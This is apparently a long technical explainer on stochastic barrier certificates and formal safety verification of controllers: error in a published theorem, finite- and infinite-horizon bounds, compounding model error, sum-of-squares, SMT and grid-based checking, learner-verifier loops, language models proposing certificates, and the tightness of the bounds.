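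A random walk shows the missing part. Let $h$ go up or down by a small amount $s$ with equal probability, and record its value capped at $\theta$. When $h$ is at $\theta$, the capped value either stays there or falls by $s$ on the next step, an average loss of $s/2$. With smaller steps, the average loss per visit to $\theta$ is smaller but there are more visits, so the total loss doesn't vanish. For Brownian motion, the total is half of a quantity called the *local time* at $\theta$. $U$ has no term for this loss, so it ends up above $h$.

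Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result. In their example, the controller cancels the drift toward the boundary exactly when the state reaches it, but the noise can still push the state across. The error also affects Clark's results for higher relative degree and for noisy sensors, because their proofs use the same theorem.

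The condition does give a guarantee for a finite period if $h$ has a maximum $h_{\max}$. Suppose the expected rate of change of $h$ is at least $-\lambda h$. Then $e^{\lambda t}h$ doesn't fall on average before the exit, and it follows that

$$\Pr(\text{safe up to time }T)\ \ge\ \frac{h(x_0)}{h_{\max}}\,e^{-\lambda T}.$$

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound of this kind, but prints $h_{\max}T$ in the exponent where the derivation gives $\lambda T$. With $\lambda=1$ per second, even if the system starts where $h$ is at its maximum, the bound guarantees only a 37% probability of survival after one second and 0.005% after ten.

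A system without noise stays safe even if $h$ shrinks by a fixed fraction $\lambda$ at each step, because $h$ never reaches zero. Noise removes this guarantee, since a small fluctuation can push $h$ below zero once it is close. Setting $\lambda=0$ requires that $h$ not decrease in expectation. The bound then no longer decays, and the survival probability is at least $h(x_0)/h_{\max}$ forever. But if $h$ reaches its maximum at only one point and noise always keeps the system from staying there, the condition fails at that point, because noise can only lower $h$ from its maximum.

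### Why reciprocal barrier functions work

Clark's paper also contains a version of the theorem that holds. It uses a *reciprocal* barrier function, such as $B=1/h$, which goes to infinity at the boundary. The controller keeps the expected rate of increase of $B$ below $\alpha_3(h)$, where $\alpha_3$ is increasing and $\alpha_3(0)=0$.

When $h$ has a maximum, the finite-time bound explains why this works. The expected rate of increase is then at most $c=\alpha_3(h_{\max})$, so the probability that $B$ reaches a level $K$ by time $T$ is at most

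$$\frac{B(x_0)+cT}{K}.$$

To reach the boundary, $B$ must pass every level $K$. The probability of reaching the boundary by time $T$ is therefore smaller than every positive number, so it is zero. This holds for every $T$, so the system stays safe forever with probability 1. Clark's original proof used the same induction over crossings as the false theorem. The replacement proof by So and colleagues includes the local time.

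The guarantee needs a strong push away from the boundary. If $\mu$ is the *drift* of $h$ (its expected rate of change) and $\sigma_h$ is the strength of its noise, the condition on $B=1/h$ works out as

$$\mu\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_h^2}{h}-h^2\alpha_3(h).$$

Near the boundary the last term vanishes, so the drift has to grow at least like $\sigma_h^2/h$.

A drift that grows without bound as $h$ approaches zero must also grow fast enough to keep $h$ positive. For example, So and colleagues consider $\mu=\gamma\sigma_h^2h^{-p}$. If $p<1$ and the noise doesn't vanish, $h$ reaches zero with positive probability, even though the drift becomes infinite there. If $p=1$, $h$ never reaches zero as long as $\gamma$ is at least $1/2$. If $p>1$, any positive $\gamma$ is enough. The threshold is thus $\tfrac12\sigma_h^2/h$, half the drift required with $B=1/h$.

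The distance between a particle in Brownian motion and a fixed point follows the same equation. In $d$ dimensions, this distance has an outward drift with $p=1$ and $\gamma=(d-1)/2$. On a line, $\gamma=0$ and the particle hits the point. In a plane, $\gamma=1/2$ and the particle comes arbitrarily close to the point but never hits it. In three-dimensional space, $\gamma=1$, the value for $B=1/h$, and the particle eventually moves away for good. The lemma by So and colleagues states that $h$ stays above some positive level in all the safe cases, but their appendix shows that $h$ comes arbitrarily close to zero at $\gamma=1/2$, as the distance does in the plane.

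No real machine can produce unlimited drift. If noise moves a vehicle by about 10 cm in a second, the vehicle must retreat at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 cm from the boundary, 5 m/s at 1 mm and 50 m/s at 0.1 mm to meet the threshold. Nishimura and Hoshino conclude that safety with probability 1 generally requires either noise that vanishes at the boundary or a control action that diverges there. By the block argument, escape is certain if the actuators have limits, the safe set is bounded and the noise acts everywhere in it.

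Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a limit in simulated cruise control, with noise in the car's speed and the gap to the car ahead. They compared a reciprocal function with the milder requirement that $h$ not fall on average.

| Controller | Safe runs, unlimited braking | Safe runs, braking limited to half of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal function | 90% | 25% |
| $h$ must not fall on average | 70% | 65% |

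Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the gap between 90% and 70% could be chance, but the drop from 90% to 25% is too large to be. The reciprocal controller relied on a burst of force near the boundary that peaked at about 2.6 times gravity. Even without a limit, it fell short of 100%, presumably because the simulation updated every half millisecond, while the proof assumes continuous control.

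### When an infinite-time bound can be useful

An infinite-time bound below 1 needs something that keeps the risk from recurring indefinitely. The examples below cover the main possibilities.

| What limits the risk | Example | Escape probability over all time | What makes escape certain again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances have a firm bound | The deviation $e_{t+1}=\tfrac12e_t+w_t$ starts at 0, with disturbances of at most 1 and limits at $-5$ and $5$ | 0 | Gaussian noise of any strength |
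| Noise vanishes near a resting point | A deviation starts at 1, each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and 100 is unsafe | at most 1% | A small disturbance that persists at rest |
| The system drifts away from the boundary | A reserve of 10 units gains with probability 0.6 | 1.7% | A storage limit |
| The run ends in a safe final state | The operator parks the robot after one return in a thousand | about 0.1% | Restarting the robot every time |
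| The risks per step have a finite sum | The risk starts at one in a million and halves at every step | at most two in a million | A risk that levels off above zero |

Small changes to the model can move a system out of this table. In the second row, the average multiplier is 1, so the deviation divided by 100 is a valid certificate. But if a persistent disturbance keeps the deviation from falling below 0.01, 23 multiplications by 1.5 in a row are enough to take it past 100 from any safe state. The chance of escaping within 23 steps is therefore always at least one in 8.4 million, so the system is certain to escape eventually.

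Shutting a machine down limits its total risk only if the machine is safe when it is off. Even then, the time horizon returns, because the bound over infinite time depends on how long the machine stays in service. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, each with a failure risk of $10^{-9}$, and has the same chance of being retired at every step. The probability that it fails before retirement is 24% if it retires after one year on average, and 76% if it retires after ten years on average.

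A declining risk per step adds up to a finite total over all time only if it falls fast enough. If the risk at step $t$ is $10^{-6}/t^2$, the total is 1.6 in a million. If it is $10^{-6}/t$, the total grows without limit and eventual failure is certain, although the chance of failure within a billion steps is only 0.002%. In the Weibull curve with $\kappa=0.6$ from the fits to AI agents' task success, the hazard declines like $t^{-0.4}$, which is much too slow for a finite total.

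### How model error compounds

A certificate that holds forever in the model can still provide a weaker guarantee about the real system as time passes. Dalrymple and colleagues show this with a $(1-\epsilon)^n$ calculation, which assumes that the proof is perfect but the model may be wrong at each step.

The finite-time bound extends this to certificates that already allow some risk. Suppose that, for every possible event in the next step, the model's probability differs from the real one by at most $\epsilon$. Replace every value of $B$ above 1 by 1, which leaves the certificate valid. The expected next value of $B$ in reality is then at most $\epsilon$ higher than in the model. A certificate with no allowance in the model therefore has an allowance of $c=\epsilon$ in reality, and the probability of escape by step $T$ is at most

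$$B(x_0)+\epsilon T .$$

If a model has an error of one in a million per step, an infinite-time bound of 1% proved in that model loosens as the error adds up over time. The bound becomes 2% at 10,000 steps and is vacuous near a million, as in the earlier table.

$\epsilon$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-11}$ to keep the contribution of model error below 1% for a year at ten steps a second. Data alone can hardly establish a value this small, because showing with 95% confidence that a single kind of event is that rare would take about 300 years of operation without the event, under unchanged conditions.

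Errors from numerical approximation can accumulate in the same way. Tkachev and Abate note that when a method divides a continuous state space into cells, the error in the computed probability grows in proportion to the number of steps, so such methods can't handle an infinite horizon directly. They use absorbing sets to reduce the problem to a finite horizon with a known remaining error.

Model error doesn't have to compound if the certificate allows for it from the start. Suppose the designer of the reserve knows only that the probability of a gain is at least 0.55 at every step. The function $(9/11)^x$ is a valid certificate for every probability in that range, even if the probability changes from step to step. Starting from 10 units, it bounds the escape probability at 13%. This is weaker than the 1.7% bound for a probability known to be 0.6, but it still holds for all time. If the range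 extends down to 0.5, no useful infinite-time bound remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict accurately. The model includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. The set has to include what people actually do, but if it is too large, there may be no policy that passes the check.

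The per-step error $\epsilon$ can also grow with time. If it starts near zero and rises by one in a billion at every step, the accumulated error reaches 5% after 10,000 steps and 100% after about 45,000. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that designers should assume conditions will change, because using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They recommend a world model whose assumptions people can audit or monitor while the system runs.

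## How is a certificate found, and what does checking it involve?

The certificate for the reserve, $(2/3)^x$, takes one line of algebra to check. For most systems nobody can guess such a formula, so a computer has to search for one. The computer also has to check the conditions in every state, and a system with continuous variables has infinitely many. Some methods use algebra to cover all the states at once. Others prove that no state violates the conditions, or check a finite grid of states with enough margin to guarantee that the conditions also hold between grid points.

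### Sums of squares

Suppose two quantities follow

$$\dot y_1=-y_1,\qquad \dot y_2=4y_1-y_2 .$$

Both start between $-1$ and $1$, and any state with $y_2\ge 6$ is unsafe. A designer tries the barrier certificate $B=a\,y_1^2+y_2^2-25$ with an unknown number $a$. $B$ must be zero or negative at the start, positive in unsafe states, and never increasing. Its rate of decrease is

$$-\dot B=2\,(a\,y_1^2-4y_1y_2+y_2^2).$$

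With $a=5$, the bracket equals $(y_2-2y_1)^2+y_1^2$. A sum of squares can't be negative, so $B$ never increases, whatever the state. At the start, $B$ is at most $5+1-25=-19$. For the unsafe states, the useful identity is

$$B-12\,(y_2-6)=5y_1^2+(y_2-6)^2+11 .$$

Where $y_2\ge 6$, the subtracted term is zero or positive, so $B$ is at least 11. The system is safe for all time.

*Sum-of-squares programming* automates this search. It writes a polynomial as $m^{\top}Qm$, where $m$ lists the products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. If $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, the polynomial is a sum of squares. In the example, $m=(y_1,y_2)$ and

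$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}a&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no negative eigenvalue exactly when $a\ge 4$. In larger problems, a convex optimisation finds the coefficients of $B$, the matrices and the multipliers (such as the 12 above) together. It stays convex only if the unknowns don't multiply each other. Requiring $\dot B\le 0$ only where $B=0$ would multiply an unknown polynomial by the unknown $B$, so designers often use the stricter version that applies everywhere.

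The method also works with random noise. If the next state is a polynomial in the current state and the noise, the expected next value of $B$ is again a polynomial in the state.

This method can't handle models with sines, exponentials or neural networks unless the designer approximates those functions with polynomials. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of variables. For a condition of degree 8, $Q$ has 15 rows with two variables, 210 with six and 10,626 with twenty. Rounding errors may leave the optimiser's matrix with a negative eigenvalue too small to distinguish from zero. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) call these techniques numerically sensitive and generally unsound. A designer can repair such a matrix by rounding the coefficients to fractions and checking the identities again in exact arithmetic.

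### Searching for a counterexample

Edwards and colleagues start with a proposed $B$ and look for a state where it fails. With $X_0$ for the starting states and $X_u$ for the unsafe ones, they ask whether any state $x$ satisfies

$$(x\in X_0\ \text{and}\ B>0)\quad\text{or}\quad(x\in X_u\ \text{and}\ B\le 0)\quad\text{or}\quad(B=0\ \text{and}\ \dot B\ge 0).$$

If it finishes, an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") either finds such a state or proves that none exists. If none exists, $B$ is a valid certificate. The last clause requires $\dot B$ to be strictly negative where $B=0$, which rules out $-x^3$, the faulty certificate in the discussion of Nagumo's theorem.

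The choice of solver depends on the formulas. Z3 handles polynomials, while dReal also handles trigonometric and exponential terms. But dReal allows a small tolerance, so it may report a counterexample that violates only a slightly altered version of the formula. The search may then go on forever even though the candidate is valid, but any certificate that passes the check is still correct.

Solvers can also find a certificate's coefficients. For polynomial systems, Abate and colleagues fix the degree of each certificate function, leave its coefficients unknown, and reduce the conditions to polynomial inequalities that an SMT solver can try to solve. Henzinger and colleagues do the same for their certificates and can also leave the controller's coefficients unknown.

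### A grid with a margin

For a neural network, these formulas can become very long. A grid check needs only the network's values at the grid points and a bound on how fast those values can change between points.

Let $D(x)=B(x)-\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]$ be the expected fall of a stochastic certificate in one step, which must not be negative. Suppose $D$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so that $K$ is its *Lipschitz constant*, and every state $x$ lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $g$. Then

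$$D(x)\ \ge\ D(g)-K\tau .$$

If $D(g)\ge K\tau$ at every grid point, $D$ is nonnegative everywhere.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, compute $K$ from the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the world model and the policy:

$$K=L_B\,\big(L_f\,(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

If the state shifts by one unit, the action shifts by at most $L_\pi$ and the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)$. The certificate's value then changes by at most $L_B L_f(L_\pi+1)$ at the next state and at most $L_B$ at the current one. $K$ is the sum of these two bounds, which is 6 when $L_B=2$ and $L_f=L_\pi=1$.

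The table applies this to a region with sides of length 1 and a grid spacing of 0.01. It measures distance by adding up the differences in all variables.

| | Two variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Largest distance $\tau$ from a cell's centre | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Required fall $K\tau$ at each grid point | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Time at a million cells per second | 0.01 seconds | 11.6 days |

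Halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

Because of the margin, the check alone can't prove indefinite safety. $B$ can't become negative, so it can't keep falling by 0.06 per step on average, and any system that may remain in the checked region forever fails the check. The check therefore exempts a target set, and the proof covers the run only until it reaches the target. Proving safety after that requires a separate proof about the target, for example that it is an invariant set.

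The margin also limits how small a risk bound the check can prove. A starting state outside the target must have a value of at least about $K\tau$, because $B$ has to be able to fall by that much. With the two-variable grid, the check can't prove a bound much below 6%. A uniform grid fine enough to prove a bound of one in a million would have about 36 trillion cells.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of grid cells to check by training a network $V$ and using $B=e^{V}$ as the certificate. The required margin is then a percentage of $B$ instead of a fixed amount, so it shrinks where $B$ is small. With a Lipschitz constant of 20 and a distance of 0.001, the expected next value has to be 2% below the lowest value in the cell. In their example with a required success probability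 of 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They report verifying probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

Tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constant also reduce the number of cells. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable in general, so verifiers use upper bounds. For one tiny network in the paper, the usual bound is 10 and the improved bound is 4, which is the exact value. With six variables, making the constant 2.5 times smaller reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 240.

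The grid can also be finer in some places than in others. If a grid point violates the original condition, it is a counterexample and the certificate is wrong. If it violates only the stricter condition with the margin, Badings and colleagues split its cell and check the smaller cells. They also divide the range of the noise into cells, multiply the probability of each cell by an upper bound on $B$ for noise in that cell, and add up the results to get an upper bound on the expected value.

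Instead of relying on a global Lipschitz constant, a verifier can bound a network's output over a whole box of inputs. Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it places $x-x$ between $-1$ and $1$, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. Linear bounds keep track of such relations, and splitting the box tightens them further. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes *branch-and-bound*, the standard way to combine bounding with splitting. The verifier splits the inputs, or considers an uncertain neuron separately in its active and inactive states, until it has verified every piece or found a counterexample. Graphics processors can work on many pieces at once. For continuous-time certificates, the verifier must also bound the gradient of $B$. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes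 linear bounds on this gradient over many regions in parallel.

### The learner-verifier loop

A checker needs a candidate to check. In the *learner-verifier loop*, one program trains a neural network as the certificate and another tries to refute it. The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, produces an initial policy.
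2. The learner trains a network for $B$ on a finite set of states and adjusts the policy at the same time. The training penalises starting states where $B$ is too high, unsafe states where it is too low, and other states where it doesn't fall enough on average. It also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because smaller ones permit a coarser grid.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space with the grid method.
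4. If every check passes, the algorithm returns the policy and its certificate.
5. Otherwise, the learner adds the counterexamples to its training states, the verifier refines the grid, and the loop goes back to step 2.
6. If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unknown".

Perfect results in training don't replace the third step, because the learner sees only some states and estimates each expected value from a sample of the noise.

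Žikelić and colleagues certified three simulated tasks in which the system had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. With a three-hour limit per run, the highest success probabilities they could verify were 93.3% for a two-variable system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. These guarantees have no fixed time horizon, but the world model, its Lipschitz constant and the noise distribution had to be known in advance.

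Adjusting the policy made a large difference in a second experiment, where the policies had only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, the search succeeded on two of them, with verified probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%.

Edwards and colleagues run the loop with SMT solvers on continuous-time systems without noise. A solver returns only one counterexample at a time, which gives the learner little information, so they add random points around it and follow the gradient toward worse violations. They ran each system ten times from different random starts, usually with at most 25 rounds per run. Three of their systems had only a safety requirement.

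| System | Runs that found a certificate | Average time when successful | Time spent on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, no control | 100% | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| 3 variables, 1 control input | 90% | 11.9 s | 2.5 s |
| 8 variables, no control | 70% | 52.0 s | 32.8 s |

Checking took almost all the remaining time. The eight-variable result is less impressive than it looks, because its certificate was a linear function, which is easier to check than a network with curved activation functions. The systems in the table are also small compared with a large AI system, whose policy has far more parameters and a far bigger state.

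### Language models as proposers

A certificate's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so a language model can propose one. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with one to eight variables. The set includes both linear and nonlinear systems, and both continuous-time and discrete-time ones. For 68 of them, the model also had to propose a controller. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

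| Language model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

The framework uses three agents. One looks up a similar system that the framework has already solved, another proposes a certificate, and the third checks it. The checking agent first tests the certificate on 5,000 sampled states and rejects it if any state violates the conditions. Proposals that pass go to an SMT solver (Z3, Yices or cvc5), which has to prove that no state violates the conditions. If it can't, the proposing agent gets the counterexamples and tries again.

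Most of the improvement came from these retries. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems with its first proposal in the framework, only eight more than with a single prompt. The other 41 needed further attempts, and the framework allows up to 24 of these. Both models are more than a year old, so their success rates are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

The 90% success rate depends on how hard the tasks were. In one published solution, a nonlinear system with four variables has a separate, unlimited control input for each variable, so the controller can push every variable toward zero, and a sphere serves as the certificate. The braking car is a harder problem in this respect because its brakes are limited. The ten systems that the framework didn't solve have complicated nonlinear dynamics, including mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solvers often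 timed out on harder cases.

When a formula to be checked contains terms that the solver can't handle, the agent may replace them with Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that closely match a function near one point. The proof then covers the real system only if it accounts for the approximation error.

### Certificates fitted to sampled runs

All these checks require a world model that the verifier can evaluate in any state. Without one, a designer can record runs of the real system and fit a certificate to them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) does this for systems that behave deterministically but start from a random state.

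Their guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\beta$ over the choice of recorded runs, a new run whose starting state comes from the same distribution violates the certificate's conditions with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The confidence is below 1 because the recorded runs may be unrepresentative. The bound on $\varepsilon$ depends on how many of the recorded runs were needed to produce the certificate. If a few would have been enough, new runs are more likely to satisfy its conditions.

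For a two-variable model of a jet engine, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 runs and about six minutes of computing time to obtain a risk bound of $\varepsilon\approx1.5\%$ with 99% confidence. An older method, which samples pairs of a state and its successor across the whole state space, needed 257,149 pairs and about 85 minutes, but it gave 99% confidence that no run at all is unsafe. For a four-variable system, the older method would need at least $10^{19}$ samples. Rickard and colleagues used 100 runs for that system, but obtained a weak risk bound of 21%.

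The chance that the sample was misleading doesn't grow with use, but the chance of at least one violation grows with each run. If the system restarts from a new random state each time, a risk of 1.5% per run allows an even chance of at least one violation within about 47 runs.

Each recorded run is also finite, so Rickard and colleagues let $B$ rise slowly, provided that it rises over a period $T$ by less than the gap between its highest starting value and its lowest unsafe value. Rickard and colleagues also add a margin like the one in the grid method, because the recordings don't show what the system does between recorded moments. Computing this margin requires limits on how fast the system's motion can change, which the recordings alone can't establish.

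### What a failed search means

Checking a certificate can take far less work than finding one. Given $a=5$ and the corresponding squares, checking only requires multiplying out the brackets, whereas the search has to explore many candidates, each of which may need its own check. But this advantage depends on the form of the certificate. In one experiment by Edwards and colleagues, on convergence to a resting point in a system with three variables and three control inputs, learning took 0.03 seconds and the whole run took 39 seconds on average. Checking took up almost all of that time because a bare function comes without the intermediate steps of a proof.

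A failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Suppose the designer of the two-variable example had tried only circles, that is, $a=1$. At $y_1=y_2=3.6$, $\dot B$ is positive, so a solver would reject the candidate. The system is nevertheless safe, as the ellipse with $a=5$ proves. The counterexample rules out only that one candidate function. Proving the system unsafe would require a path from a starting state to an unsafe one.

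A search can also fail even when a suitable certificate exists among the candidates it covers. The grid may be too coarse, the solver may run out of time, or the training may get stuck. A sum-of-squares search can miss a certificate because some polynomials, such as $x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1$, are never negative but aren't sums of squares. For a system with random noise, the escape probability, as a function of the starting state, always satisfies the three conditions for a stochastic certificate. A best possible certificate therefore exists, but it may have no formula that a computer can search for. No method can settle every case, because safety is undecidable even for some systems with very simple dynamics, as Taheri and colleagues note.

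### What remains to be trusted

Errors in the training code or in a language model's reasoning can waste time, but they can't make a false certificate pass a sound check. The guarantee depends on other parts:

- The world model has to be right, including the constants derived from it. If the true $L_f$ in the grid example is 1.5 instead of 1, $K$ rises from 6 to 8, and a margin of 0.06 no longer covers the gaps in the two-variable grid.
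- The noise must follow the assumed distribution, or one of a range of distributions that the certificate allows for. If the reserve's true probability of a gain is 0.55 instead of 0.6, $(2/3)^x$ rises by about 4% per step on average, and its bound of 1.7% is no longer valid.
- The unsafe set must contain every state that people want to avoid, and the system must start where the certificate assumes.
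- The theorem that turns the conditions into a guarantee must be true, unlike Clark's refuted theorem.
- The verifier's code must be correct. SMT solvers are large programs, although some can write out a proof for a much smaller program to check.
- The arithmetic must be exact, or err only on the safe side. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so a computed fall of $10^{-8}$ there may be a rounding error. A verifier can guard against this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up.

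The machine must also run the policy that the verifier checked. Edwards and colleagues round the coefficients of their networks before verification, so the proof applies to the rounded version. If an engineer later compresses the policy's network to fit a smaller processor, the policy's actions can change slightly, and the proof then applies only if its margins cover the change.

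## How far above the true escape probability are the bounds?

A certificate proves an upper bound on the escape probability, so a bound of 10% is correct whether the true value is 10% or one in a billion. Measuring the gap requires the true value, which *probabilistic model checking* can compute if the model has finitely many states and known probabilities.

### Exact values on a finite model

Take a small version of the reserve, which gains a unit with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise loses one. It starts with 2 units, and the run ends safely if it reaches 4. Let $u(x)$ be the escape probability from $x$ units. Then $u(0)=1$, $u(4)=0$, and

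$$u(x)=0.6\,u(x+1)+0.4\,u(x-1)\qquad\text{for } x=1,2,3 .$$

These three equations have one solution, with $u(2)=4/13$, or 30.8%.

*Value iteration* is a common method for larger models. It starts with $u=1$ in the unsafe states and $u=0$ everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates the right-hand side. After $k$ rounds, $u(2)$ is the probability of escaping within $k$ steps, which is 16% after two rounds, 23.7% after four and 27.4% after six. The values approach the answer from below, so a solver that stops early reports too low a risk.

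Linear programming computes the escape probability by minimizing an upper bound on it. It finds the smallest function $u(x)\ge 0$ that is at least 1 in unsafe states and at least its own expected next value in safe states. These are the three conditions for a stochastic barrier certificate, so a model checker that uses linear programming is searching for a certificate, with a separate unknown for each state.

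The number of unknowns is the main obstacle. Twenty warehouse robots with five states each have $5^{20}$ joint states, about 95 trillion. Some model checkers store the model as a decision diagram, which saves memory when many parts of the model are alike. Abate and colleagues call these techniques the state of the art for finite systems, but the techniques don't extend to systems with infinitely many states.

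### The smallest certificate

The escape probability is itself a valid certificate, because at a safe state it equals its expected value at the next step. By Ville's inequality, every other certificate is at least as large in every state, so the escape probability is the smallest certificate and the bound it gives is exact.

The starting value of any other certificate $B$ splits into three parts:

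$$B(x_0)=\Pr(\text{escape})\cdot b+F+R .$$

- $b$ is the average value of $B$ at the moment of escape. It exceeds 1 if $B$ jumps past 1.
- $F$ is the total amount by which $B$ falls on average before the run escapes or ends.
- $R$ is what the runs that never escape still contribute to the average of $B$ in the long run.

When the certificate is the true escape probability, $b=1$ and $F=R=0$. Any excess in another certificate's bound comes from one of these three terms.

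The uncapped reserve shows the effect of $F$. From 10 units, its escape probability is 1.7%, which the certificate $(2/3)^x$ gives exactly. The certificate $0.8^x$ gives a bound of 10.7%. It is also valid, because its expected next value is 98% of its current value. Because it equals 1 when the reserve runs out and goes to zero in the runs that survive, the whole excess of nine percentage points comes from its average fall of 2% per step.

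Now let the run end safely at 20 units, which leaves the true escape probability at 1.7%. The linear certificate $1-x/20$ gives a bound of 50%. The certificate's value falls by one percentage point per step on average, and a run lasts 48.3 steps on average, so the expected total drop is 48.3 points. This drop accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the true probability.

A larger family of functions contains better certificates. The best quadratic is $(y^2+3y)/460$ and the best cubic is $(y^3-12y^2+65y)/4500$, where $y=20-x$ is the number of units still missing.

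| Functions searched | Lowest bound from 10 units |
|---|---|
| Linear | 50% |
| Quadratic | 28% |
| Cubic | 10% |
| Exponential plus a constant | 1.7% (exact) |

The logarithmic networks of Badings and colleagues use the exponential form $B=e^V$. For the uncapped reserve, a straight line would be enough for $V$. Another option is a *piecewise* certificate, which uses a different formula in each region and so can be steep in one place without being steep everywhere. If a piecewise certificate has one constant for each state, those constants are the same unknowns that the model checker solves for.

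### Cells with interval probabilities

A designer can apply model checking to continuous states by dividing the state space into cells. Different states in a cell have different probabilities of moving to a given neighbouring cell, so the model stores the interval from the lowest to the highest. The solver computes an upper bound on the escape probability by using the least favourable probabilities in these intervals at every step, and a lower bound by using the most favourable ones.

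Suppose each level of the small reserve stands for such a cell, and the chance of a gain varies between 0.55 and 0.65 within it. The escape probability from level 2 is then between 22% and 40%. If finer cells narrow the chance of a gain to between 0.575 and 0.625, the escape probability is between 26% and 35%. Because this *interval abstraction* gives both a lower and an upper bound, it shows how loose the upper bound can be, which a certificate does not.

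Over infinite time, though, an interval abstraction can fail where a simple certificate works. Suppose the deviation $e$ starts at 1, each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the unsafe level is 100. The certificate $e/100$ proves that the probability of ever reaching that level is at most 1%. In a grid, the lowest cell covers all deviations from 0 up to some positive number. A state near the top of that cell has a 50% chance of moving to a higher cell in the next step, while a state near zero has no chance of doing so.

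The solver has to allow for the 50% chance each time, so the deviation never settles in the abstraction. Escape is then certain, and the upper bound is 100% however fine the grid is, while the true probability is between 0.67% and 1%. The certificate's bound exceeds the true probability only because of $b$, since the deviation can jump from just below 100 to almost 150.

### Conditions that lose nothing in principle

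Most certificate conditions are sufficient but not known to be necessary, so a search may fail because of the condition itself. One exception is the reach-avoid condition with a factor $\lambda$ just below 1, which gives a lower bound on the probability of finishing a task safely.

Bai Xue first proved that, for a single starting state whose true probability of success exceeds a threshold, some function $v$ meets this condition for some $\lambda$ and proves that threshold. In December 2025, Cao and colleagues still listed as an open question whether one function could cover a whole region of starting states. Xue and Luke Ong showed in 2026 that it can, but their function may have jumps, which makes it hard for a computer to approximate.

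*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that the jumps can be avoided if the safe set is bounded and the noise spreads the next state out enough. A continuous certificate then exists, and so does a polynomial one. Additive noise with a bounded density meets the noise condition. The reserve doesn't meet it, because from each level it can move to only two others. For polynomial systems that meet both conditions, a sum-of-squares search must succeed at some finite degree, but the theorem doesn't give that degree.

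Xue tested the method on two simulated two-variable systems and compared the certified success probabilities with Monte Carlo estimates, which come from random simulation. The table gives the highest threshold certified with $\lambda=0.9999$.

| Degree of the polynomial | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none of those tested (70% or more) | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 14 | 80% | 40% |
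| 16 | 83% | 50% |
| 18 | 83% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 84.5% | 58.2% |

The choice of $\lambda$ mattered as much as the degree. A run that finishes after 50 steps contributes $\lambda^{50}$ times its probability to the bound. This factor is 99.5% with $\lambda=0.9999$ but only 0.5% with $\lambda=0.9$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the certified bound for the first system stayed below 70% at every degree.

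The gaps at degree 18 are about 1.5 and 3 percentage points. The bounds may be tighter than this, because 83% and 55% were the highest thresholds Xue tried. But the true gap could also be larger, because each estimate is the lowest result from 10,000 starting states, with 10,000 runs from each, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. For the first system, the random error for one starting state is about 0.4 points.

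The simulations ran for at most 1,000 steps, so they could miss later escapes. A starting state between the sampled ones could also have a higher escape probability. The certified bounds hold for every starting state and without a time limit, apart from numerical errors in the optimisation.

### The same system under different conditions

In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, the condition and the family of functions both affect the bound. The system has two variables that shrink by about 40% per step, with small bounded noise added. From every permitted starting state, it reaches the target within two steps and never comes close to the edge of the safe set, so its true probability of success is 100%.

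They tried to certify 80% with neural networks, allowing ten rounds of the learner-verifier loop.

| Condition | Two layers of 4 neurons | Two layers of 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate plus ranking supermartingale | failed | failed |
| $v$ never falls on average, and the run is certain to end | failed | certified |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale that falls by a fixed amount | failed | certified |
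| Reach-avoid supermartingale that falls by a fixed fraction | failed | certified |
| Condition with $\lambda$ | certified | certified |

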